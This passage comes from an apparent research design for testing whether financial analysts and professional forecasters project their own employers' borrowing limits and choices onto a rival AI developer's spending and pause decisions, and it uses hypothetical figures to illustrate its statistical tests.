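where "own" is 1 if the analyst's company can borrow and "told" is 1 if she read about the bond sale. The analysts know that separate lotteries decided each company's loan, so their own result is no evidence about the rival. If they aren't projecting, *b* should be about zero. If they are, those who can borrow will forecast more, and *b* + *d* shows how much of that gap remains once they know the rival can borrow too.

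Suppose that among analysts who read about the bond sale, those with loans forecast $84 billion on average and those without forecast $73 billion. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of $20 billion, the standard error of this $11 billion gap is about $3.3 billion. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, whereas a gap of $1 billion easily could.

The analysts' estimates of the rival's limits help rule out anchoring. An analyst used to planning with small sums may write down a small number for the rival without believing it is short of money. If analysts are projecting, those who can't borrow will also think the rival can't. To check for wishful forecasting, the researchers can pay some analysts more when the rival spends a lot and others more when it spends little.

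In the second stage, professional forecasters make forecasts about real companies. They also say what limits their own employers face and what they would do if they ran OpenAI after a security breach. Half answer these questions before forecasting and half afterwards, since the order can affect the answers. A random half also get a fact sheet about the developer's cash, debts and past pauses. If forecasters who would pause give a 30% chance of a pause, compared with 10% from those who would not, the fact sheet should shrink that 20-point gap a lot. A gap of 16 points among those who read it would suggest that they are projecting their own choices onto the developer.

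This stage is less conclusive because nobody assigned the forecasters their views at random. Those who would pause may know more about the company than the others do, or less. But the researchers can measure the gap between the two groups' forecasts before the outcome is known. Forecasts on the same question are compared with the same result, so any difference between them is also a difference between their errors. The researchers need the outcome only to learn which group was closer.

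Asking the same questions about many developers would give a sharper test of whether a forecaster projects her employer's limits onto them. If she does, and her employer can't borrow, her spending forecasts should be fairly accurate for a developer that is also short of credit, and further below actual spending for developers that can borrow more easily. If her errors were just as large for developers with limits like her employer's, projection would be a poor explanation for those errors.
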